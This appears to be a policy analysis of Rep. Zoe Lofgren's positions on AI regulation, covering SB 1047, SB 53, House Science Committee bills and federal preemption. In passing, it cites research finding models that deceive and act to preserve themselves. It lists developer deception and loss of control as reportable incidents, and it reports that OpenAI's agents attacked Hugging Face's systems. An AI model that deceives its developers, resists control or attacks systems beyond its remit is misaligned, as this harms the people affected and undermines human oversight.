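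Wiener and Gandhi offered evidence of what models could do, or might soon do, while Lofgren wanted evidence of harm. Her standard works reasonably well for discrimination, where a legislature can study the people affected and then write a rule. It works badly for an engineered pandemic, because the first observed case could be the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. Even Newsom agreed with Wiener, in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

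Lofgren and Eshoo's alternative for weapons was federal rules controlling the physical tools needed to make them. Someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials and equipment. But this approach does little about cyberattacks, which may require only a computer.

Researchers have since found more evidence on some of the risks Lofgren called hypothetical. A later hearing paper from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited research that found models behaving in deceptive and self-preserving ways, and research that found advanced AI can help people create biological and chemical weapons. The committee still called the risks of the most advanced models "speculative and remote" for now, though potentially catastrophic. The research findings are about what models can do, so they would not meet Lofgren's standard of harm already observed.

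### Open-weight models and the shutdown rule

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Lofgren, who called such models open source, argued that SB 1047 would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model. She argued that developers would therefore stop releasing these models, and smaller companies that could not afford to train their own would lose access. She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, which recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them.

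She also objected to the bill's "kill switch" requirement, writing that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener answered that the requirement applied only to models in the developer's possession. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had read the bill the same way in its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

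The July wording was less clear than Wiener claimed, because it applied "controlled by a developer" to derivatives and not to covered models. But it also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer probably did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. The August amendments removed the doubt. Developers can already turn off models that run on their own computers.

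To assess liability, suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model and releases its weights. A stranger spends $50,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards, then uses it to get precise instructions for an attack on a power grid. The attack causes $600 million in damage.

The stranger would be liable under ordinary criminal and civil law with either version of the bill. SB 1047 would not have added to that liability, because spending $50,000 on fine-tuning is far too little to make the stranger a "developer". The company's legal position is more complicated.

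Under the July text, the altered model was a derivative, and the company had to take reasonable steps to prevent derivatives from enabling critical harm. If it had never tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $20 million, plus damages. The attack alone would not prove a violation, so Lofgren overstated the case by describing the developer as simply liable for the misuse. But her prediction was plausible for a sufficiently dangerous model if cheap fine-tuning could defeat every available safeguard, because the company might then have had no lawful way to release it.

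Under the amended bill, the company would have had to take reasonable care, and its model would have had to "materially" enable the harm. The maximum fine stayed the same. Gandhi explained that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only when the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the bill's backers evidently meant the company to remain responsible for lightly altered copies.

The bill's final wording made this less clear. Read literally, it counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which looks like a drafting error. The company could therefore have argued that the stranger's $50,000 version was not a derivative. The Attorney General could have answered that the original model had still materially enabled the attack, but no court had to decide because the governor vetoed the bill.

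If the stranger had instead spent $40 million and used more than 3×10^25 operations, the stranger would have become a developer under both versions of the bill, with the same duties as the company. So the new $10 million threshold mainly protected small firms that adapt other people's models. It did little for the company Lofgren was worried about, the one deciding whether to release a model.

In their August letter, Lofgren and Eshoo added that closed development would entrench the largest AI companies, and that those companies could then use their influence over regulators to protect their position. Wiener's amendments had already partly addressed this concern. They reserved seats on the bill's oversight board for the open-source community and academics, and barred members with a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

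### Whether companies would leave

Lofgren saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe because of its rules.

Wiener replied that people had wrongly made the same prediction about California's privacy law. SB 1047 also applied to any company doing business in the state, so moving its headquarters would not have exempted a company. This is a good answer on relocation, but it does not address the Meta example, in which a company stayed in a market and withheld a product. Gandhi addressed withdrawal, saying it made little business sense to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy when compliance would cost relatively little.

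Companies later responded well to SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California passed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI said it was pleased with the law's path towards harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step, according to the *Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Their response is evidence against the idea that any state AI safety law would drive companies out, but it is weaker evidence about SB 1047, whose fines and limits on release were much tougher.

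### Further study, or a federal law

Lofgren ended her letter by asking the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. She supported its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and its protection for employees who report safety problems. Her remark that the bill had moved quickly puzzled Wiener, who had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. The bill had since passed five committees and a floor vote in the state Senate.

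On 15 August, Lofgren led seven other California House Democrats in asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. They were Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The group repeated most of her arguments and wrote that the bill offered "very little public safety benefit". An Assembly committee approved the bill the same day. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Lofgren's letter, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*.

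In the letter of 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker, Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that states should defer to Congress on AI regulation. They credited Wiener with "great improvements", especially the new public reporting. They noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, but argued that AI was different because the federal government would have to negotiate international rules for it and protect the country's lead over China.

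Gandhi answered that Congress could preempt SB 1047 at any time by passing its own law. Under the final text, the act would not apply where federal law preempted it. Lofgren's request that California defer to federal rules on catastrophic risk was awkward, because those rules did not yet exist and she had also objected to relying on standards that did not yet exist.

### The veto and her influence on it

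The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Lofgren praised the veto the same day, saying that any AI risk framework should rest on empirical data and that the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024)).

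Lofgren's opposition helped the campaign against the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* cited her letter to Wiener, and the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) quoted the eight House members. Gandhi complained that the members' arguments echoed industry talking points, a criticism similar to one Lofgren had faced in the antitrust fight.

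It is unclear how much Lofgren influenced Newsom, who also heard from Google, Mozilla, investors and others. His veto message mentions guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears in her first letter, and he too wanted rules based on empirical evidence. But his main objection was that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to cover. It could therefore miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. That was not one of her main arguments, and he did not mention open-weight models. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

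Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, asked the House members who had sought the veto to lead in Congress on the provisions they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

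### SB 53

Newsom convened a working group to carry out the further study Lofgren had asked for. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The principles in the group's draft report closely echoed the vetoed bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025)).

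SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish detailed safety frameworks. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law neither requires developers to be able to shut down their models nor bans the release of a dangerous model.

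SB 53 keeps the parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had praised (whistleblower protection, public reporting and a plan for CalCompute) and drops most of what she had opposed. As a result, enforcement is weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the Attorney General's suspicions.

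Lofgren does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. In November 2025 Khanna, Bera and Pelosi, who had all opposed SB 1047, called the new law "a common-sense framework" in a letter led by Doris Matsui, a Sacramento Democrat. Lofgren did not sign the letter, but it was mainly about federal attempts to block state AI laws, so her absence is weak evidence of her view of SB 53.

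## Federal AI law and oversight from the Science Committee

Lofgren opposed SB 1047 partly because she thought AI safety science was too immature to support legal duties, and partly because she thought the rules should be federal. On the Science Committee, she has worked mostly on improving that science. She wants Congress to fund research, NIST to turn the findings into tests and voluntary standards, and lawmakers to then decide which standards to make mandatory.

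The argument for putting research and standards before legal requirements is that requiring companies to test models achieves little until people agree on what a good test is. The main objection is that companies face no new obligations in the meantime, and Congress may never pass the requirements.

### The 2020 act and NIST's risk framework

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 is the clearest example of this approach. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, an outside advisory committee, and a network of AI institutes funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). It also created a task force to plan a shared computing resource for researchers and gave NIST two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

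Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who then chaired the Science Committee, led the bill with Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, the committee's senior Republican. Lofgren was also a member but does not appear to have played a leading role.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, a few weeks late. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank following it for an AI system that assesses loan applications would make someone responsible for the system (govern), work out whom it could harm (map), test its error rates for different groups of applicants (measure), and decide whether to fix it, restrict it or drop it (manage). The framework is voluntary and does not set a maximum error rate.

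In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI in decisions such as lending and hiring. As passed, it let a company that had found and fixed a violation cite its compliance with NIST's framework as a defence. Voluntary guidance is supposed to gain legal force this way, but here a state legislature provided that force, which counts against the view that states should wait for Congress.

### The 2023 letter about safety research

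In December 2023 Lofgren joined Lucas, then the committee's chair, and subcommittee leaders from both parties in a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, and planned to fund AI safety research by outside groups. The members complained that NIST had published no call for proposals and had not explained how it would choose the recipients.

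They also criticised AI safety researchers, who they said disagreed about basic definitions, relied too much on one another's work without outside review, and sometimes promoted tests without evidence that they worked. They wanted NIST to hold this research to the same scientific standards as other federally funded work.

Lofgren and Republican members signed this letter two months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, so she did not invent the argument about immature science for the fight in California. The letter's weakness is that a young field will lack settled methods, and developing them was one of the institute's main jobs. But the members asked for open competition and better evidence, and did not oppose funding the research.

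### The markup of June 2026

On 25 June 2026 the committee approved ten AI bills, eight of them unanimously, according to the House Science Committee Republicans' *Full Committee Markup*. All ten would assign the work they call for to NIST or the NSF.

Jay Obernolte, the North Carolina Democrat Valerie Foushee and the committee's chair, Brian Babin, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would measure the risks of advanced AI systems, support research and help organisations share information. The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0.

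The Commerce Department created CAISI by its own decision, so a commerce secretary could close it. If a statute established the centre, an administration could neglect it but could not simply abolish it. The committee also adopted amendments on standards for AI agents and on tracking how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own.

Lofgren called the bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Two years earlier, she had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on hypothetical risks, some of which CAISI would now measure. These positions are compatible because measuring a risk puts no duty on a company and may show whether the risk is real.

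The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would have to provide the money through a separate appropriations law. For fiscal 2026, Congress had appropriated up to $10 million.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the work the bill would give the centre. He proposed $100 million a year, which would have added $480 million over the six years, then withdrew the amendment. He said nobody yet knew the right figure, but that it would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. Lofgren also offered and withdrew an amendment on the centre's funding. Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the figure should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want to endanger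 the bill. The unanimous vote therefore shows that both parties want the centre to exist, but it does not show that they agree on how much it should be able to do.

The committee also voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, Obernolte's bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives academics and students access to computing power and data that AI research requires and few universities can afford.

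Anna Eshoo had introduced an earlier version, and Lofgren said the bill had been "ready for the finish line" in the previous Congress. The research-first approach can be slow. Congress ordered a plan for the resource in the 2020 act, a pilot began in 2024, and by mid-2026 the permanent version had only got through committee.

Lofgren welcomed the ten bills but criticised how Republicans had run the markup. She said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) that they had voted down several Democratic proposals and kept others from being considered. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned an amendment on how data centres' energy and water use affects nearby communities. Roll Call reported that Rivas told the committee the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she offered it. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that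 members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.

### The Workforce for AI Trust Act

Lofgren sponsored one of the ten bills, the Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334), with Lucas as a cosponsor. The committee approved it 35 to 0. The bill would train more people, including some from outside computer science, to judge whether AI systems are trustworthy. For example, hiring software can work as its engineers intended and still discriminate, and a lawyer or sociologist may be more likely to notice.

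At the markup, Lofgren offered a revised text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9334* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would let the NSF fund graduate and postdoctoral fellowships of up to three years, in fields that include the social sciences and humanities. Universities would have to explain how the fellows would work in teams with AI researchers. The fellows could spend time in government agencies, national laboratories or companies. The NSF would have to include reviewers from fields such as law, ethics and linguistics, where practicable, when it evaluated proposals for AI research.

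NIST would develop a workforce framework, a common vocabulary for AI jobs and the tasks, knowledge and skills they involve. A federal agency and a company that were both hiring people to test models for security flaws could then advertise for the same skills, and a university could design a course to teach them.

The bill permits but does not require the NSF to fund the fellowships, and Lofgren's text specifies no amount. NIST would have to publish the framework within a year of developing it but would have no deadline for developing it. The committee added support for independent AI testing and for research on AI's effects on jobs.

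OpenAI, Google and IBM endorsed a July 2024 version of the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy, which both wanted stricter rules for advanced AI, also endorsed it. The bill was easy for the companies to endorse because it requires nothing of them, but the other two groups' support suggests that the shortage of expertise is a real problem for people on both sides of the argument about regulation.

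### Voluntary disclosure

The day before the markup, Lofgren introduced the Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act (H.R. 9439), which concerns when companies should tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. In *Lofgren Introduces Legislation Aimed at Improving AI Labeling Practices* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026), she said labels should suit the product and warned against uniform labels "that individuals ignore or misunderstand".

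The *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act*, a U.S. House bill, would give NIST a year to set up a pilot programme to evaluate voluntary ways of disclosing AI-generated content and live conversations with AI. NIST would consult companies of different sizes, academics, civil society and other agencies. It would use the results to support voluntary standards and report to Congress within 180 days of finishing the pilot.

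For a bank's customer service chatbot with a human-sounding name and voice, the pilot might compare a single notice at the start of a call with reminders during it, and check whether customers understood either. But the bank would not have to take part, and afterwards it could still choose not to tell customers they were talking to an AI. The summary from Lofgren's office, *Voluntary Consumer AI Disclosure Pilot Act* (2026), says explicitly that the bill creates no labelling mandate and prescribes no particular warning or icon.

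People learn to ignore badly designed warnings, so there is a good case for testing them, but testing would delay any requirement. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, NIST would have until early 2028 to set up the pilot, and the bill does not limit how long the pilot could run. If it ran for a year, the report would be due around the middle of 2029. Any requirement based on the findings would come after that.

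Congress could also learn from states that already have requirements. Utah makes some businesses disclose their use of generative AI and passed further rules for mental health chatbots in 2025, according to the November 2025 letter from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui. These states' experience could give NIST evidence about compulsory notices that a voluntary pilot would not provide.

Lofgren also offered the pilot at the markup as an amendment to a bill on deceptive AI content, then withdrew the amendment. In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed her as the only sponsor of the separate pilot bill, which had not moved beyond referral to the Science Committee. Neither of her AI bills appears to have had a House floor vote by early December, and both expire when this Congress ends in January.

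She has supported binding rules as well as voluntary measures. In March 2026 she introduced a new Online Privacy Act, according to Votewiser. Its list of her bills up to October includes none with a title about the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Earlier versions of the privacy act would have bound companies, which fits the distinction she drew in 2024 between demonstrable and hypothetical risks.

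### Preemption: who should make the rules

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into H.R. 1, their main tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. House Democrats voted against the bill as a whole, which covered far more than AI, so Lofgren's vote is weak evidence of her view of the moratorium.

At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing that September on whether Congress should override state AI laws, she entered a letter from California's privacy agency into the record, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). This suggests she wanted the state's side heard, but members often submit letters without endorsing everything in them.

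President Trump then tried to act without Congress by issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Secretary to publish an evaluation of those laws, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Executive Order to challenge or deter state laws*. The order also threatened some states' federal funding.

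"This executive order is not lawful," Lofgren said the same day (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan*, 2025). She said that if the president wanted to deal with contradictory state laws, he should work with both parties in Congress on a federal standard.

Her 2025 position that the president should defer to Congress is consistent with what she told California in 2024, when she wanted the state to do the same. She did not argue in either case that states should have the final word on AI.

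Sixteen months after Lofgren asked California to hold back, there were still no federal rules, and she complained that Republicans in Congress and the White House had been "missing in action" on AI legislation. Her complaint strengthens the case for California having acted on its own while Congress did nothing. It also leaves open whether her federal standard would be a minimum that states could exceed or a maximum.

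The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published in June 2026, would require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for safety violations. For three years, it would also block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not state laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

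Trahan's office said California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms.

The draft broadly matched what Lofgren had asked for in 2024, with federal rules on catastrophic risk replacing state ones. Scott Peters, who had joined her in asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, helped release it. But the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected it the same day, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

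Lofgren has been an ex officio co-chair of that commission since Hakeem Jeffries appointed her in 2025. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead it, said the statement represented only the commission's view, and Lofgren does not appear to have taken a public position of her own on the draft. It is unclear whether she objects to preemption without stronger federal rules or did not want to break with her party's commission.

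### Audits before standards

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a separate bill drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require the largest developers of advanced models to publish information about those models, manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. Their duties would depend on their size.

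| | Lofgren's disclosure bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People who do not know they are dealing with AI | Catastrophic harm from the most advanced models |
| Companies covered | Those that volunteer | The largest frontier developers |
| What companies must do | Nothing | Publish model information, manage risks, undergo audits and report incidents |
| What it would produce | Voluntary standards and a report to Congress | Audit findings and incident reports |

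The bills deal with different risks, so a legislator can support both, but they reflect different views of what has to come first. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and Lofgren argued in the debate over SB 1047 that nobody had reliable tests for the most serious dangers. If that is still true, a mandatory audit could give false reassurance by certifying a model that nobody knows how to assess.

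Supporters of compulsory rules can reasonably reply that an auditor doesn't need a perfect test of the model to check whether a company followed its own safety plan or whether its security matches its description. Companies can also report incidents before anyone has agreed on standards, and NIST could use those reports to write better ones. On this view, the sequence Lofgren favors is partly backwards, because companies hold some of the evidence she wants and have little reason to volunteer it.

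Lofgren does not appear to have publicly stated a view on the FRONTIER Act. In September, ten House members wrote to their leaders asking for urgent action on AI legislation after OpenAI's agents attacked systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They called the recent incidents "warning shots", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The signers included Obernolte and Trahan, as well as Lieu and Foushee, whose commission had rejected Obernolte and Trahan's draft three months earlier. Lofgren did not sign the letter, though it also urged the House to take up bills that committees had already approved, as she had in June.

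### Cuts to the science agencies, and plans for 2027

Lofgren's approach depends on NIST and the NSF having enough staff and money, but the Trump administration has tried to shrink the government's science agencies. The NSF dismissed 168 employees in February 2025, though it later reinstated some of them, and then canceled more than a thousand research grants. The White House proposed cutting the NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, but Congress kept most of the money. NIST also lost staff. Agencies with fewer staff and uncertain budgets may struggle to take on new AI work, especially under bills that provide little or no extra funding.

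On their website, the House Science Committee Democrats ask federal workers fired by the administration and researchers who have lost grants to contact them. Lofgren said in a 4 November 2026 statement that this oversight would continue when Democrats took control. She also promised to restore support for scientific institutions and establish protections for federal science programmes so that a later administration could not do the same damage.

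She said much less about AI. "We need to build responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation," she said, but she didn't specify what companies would have to do or what would happen to state laws. Her call for regulations goes further than her two AI bills of 2026, neither of which would regulate a company. More detail may come from the Democrats' AI commission, which Lieu said would give Jeffries a framework for the new Congress by the end of the year.
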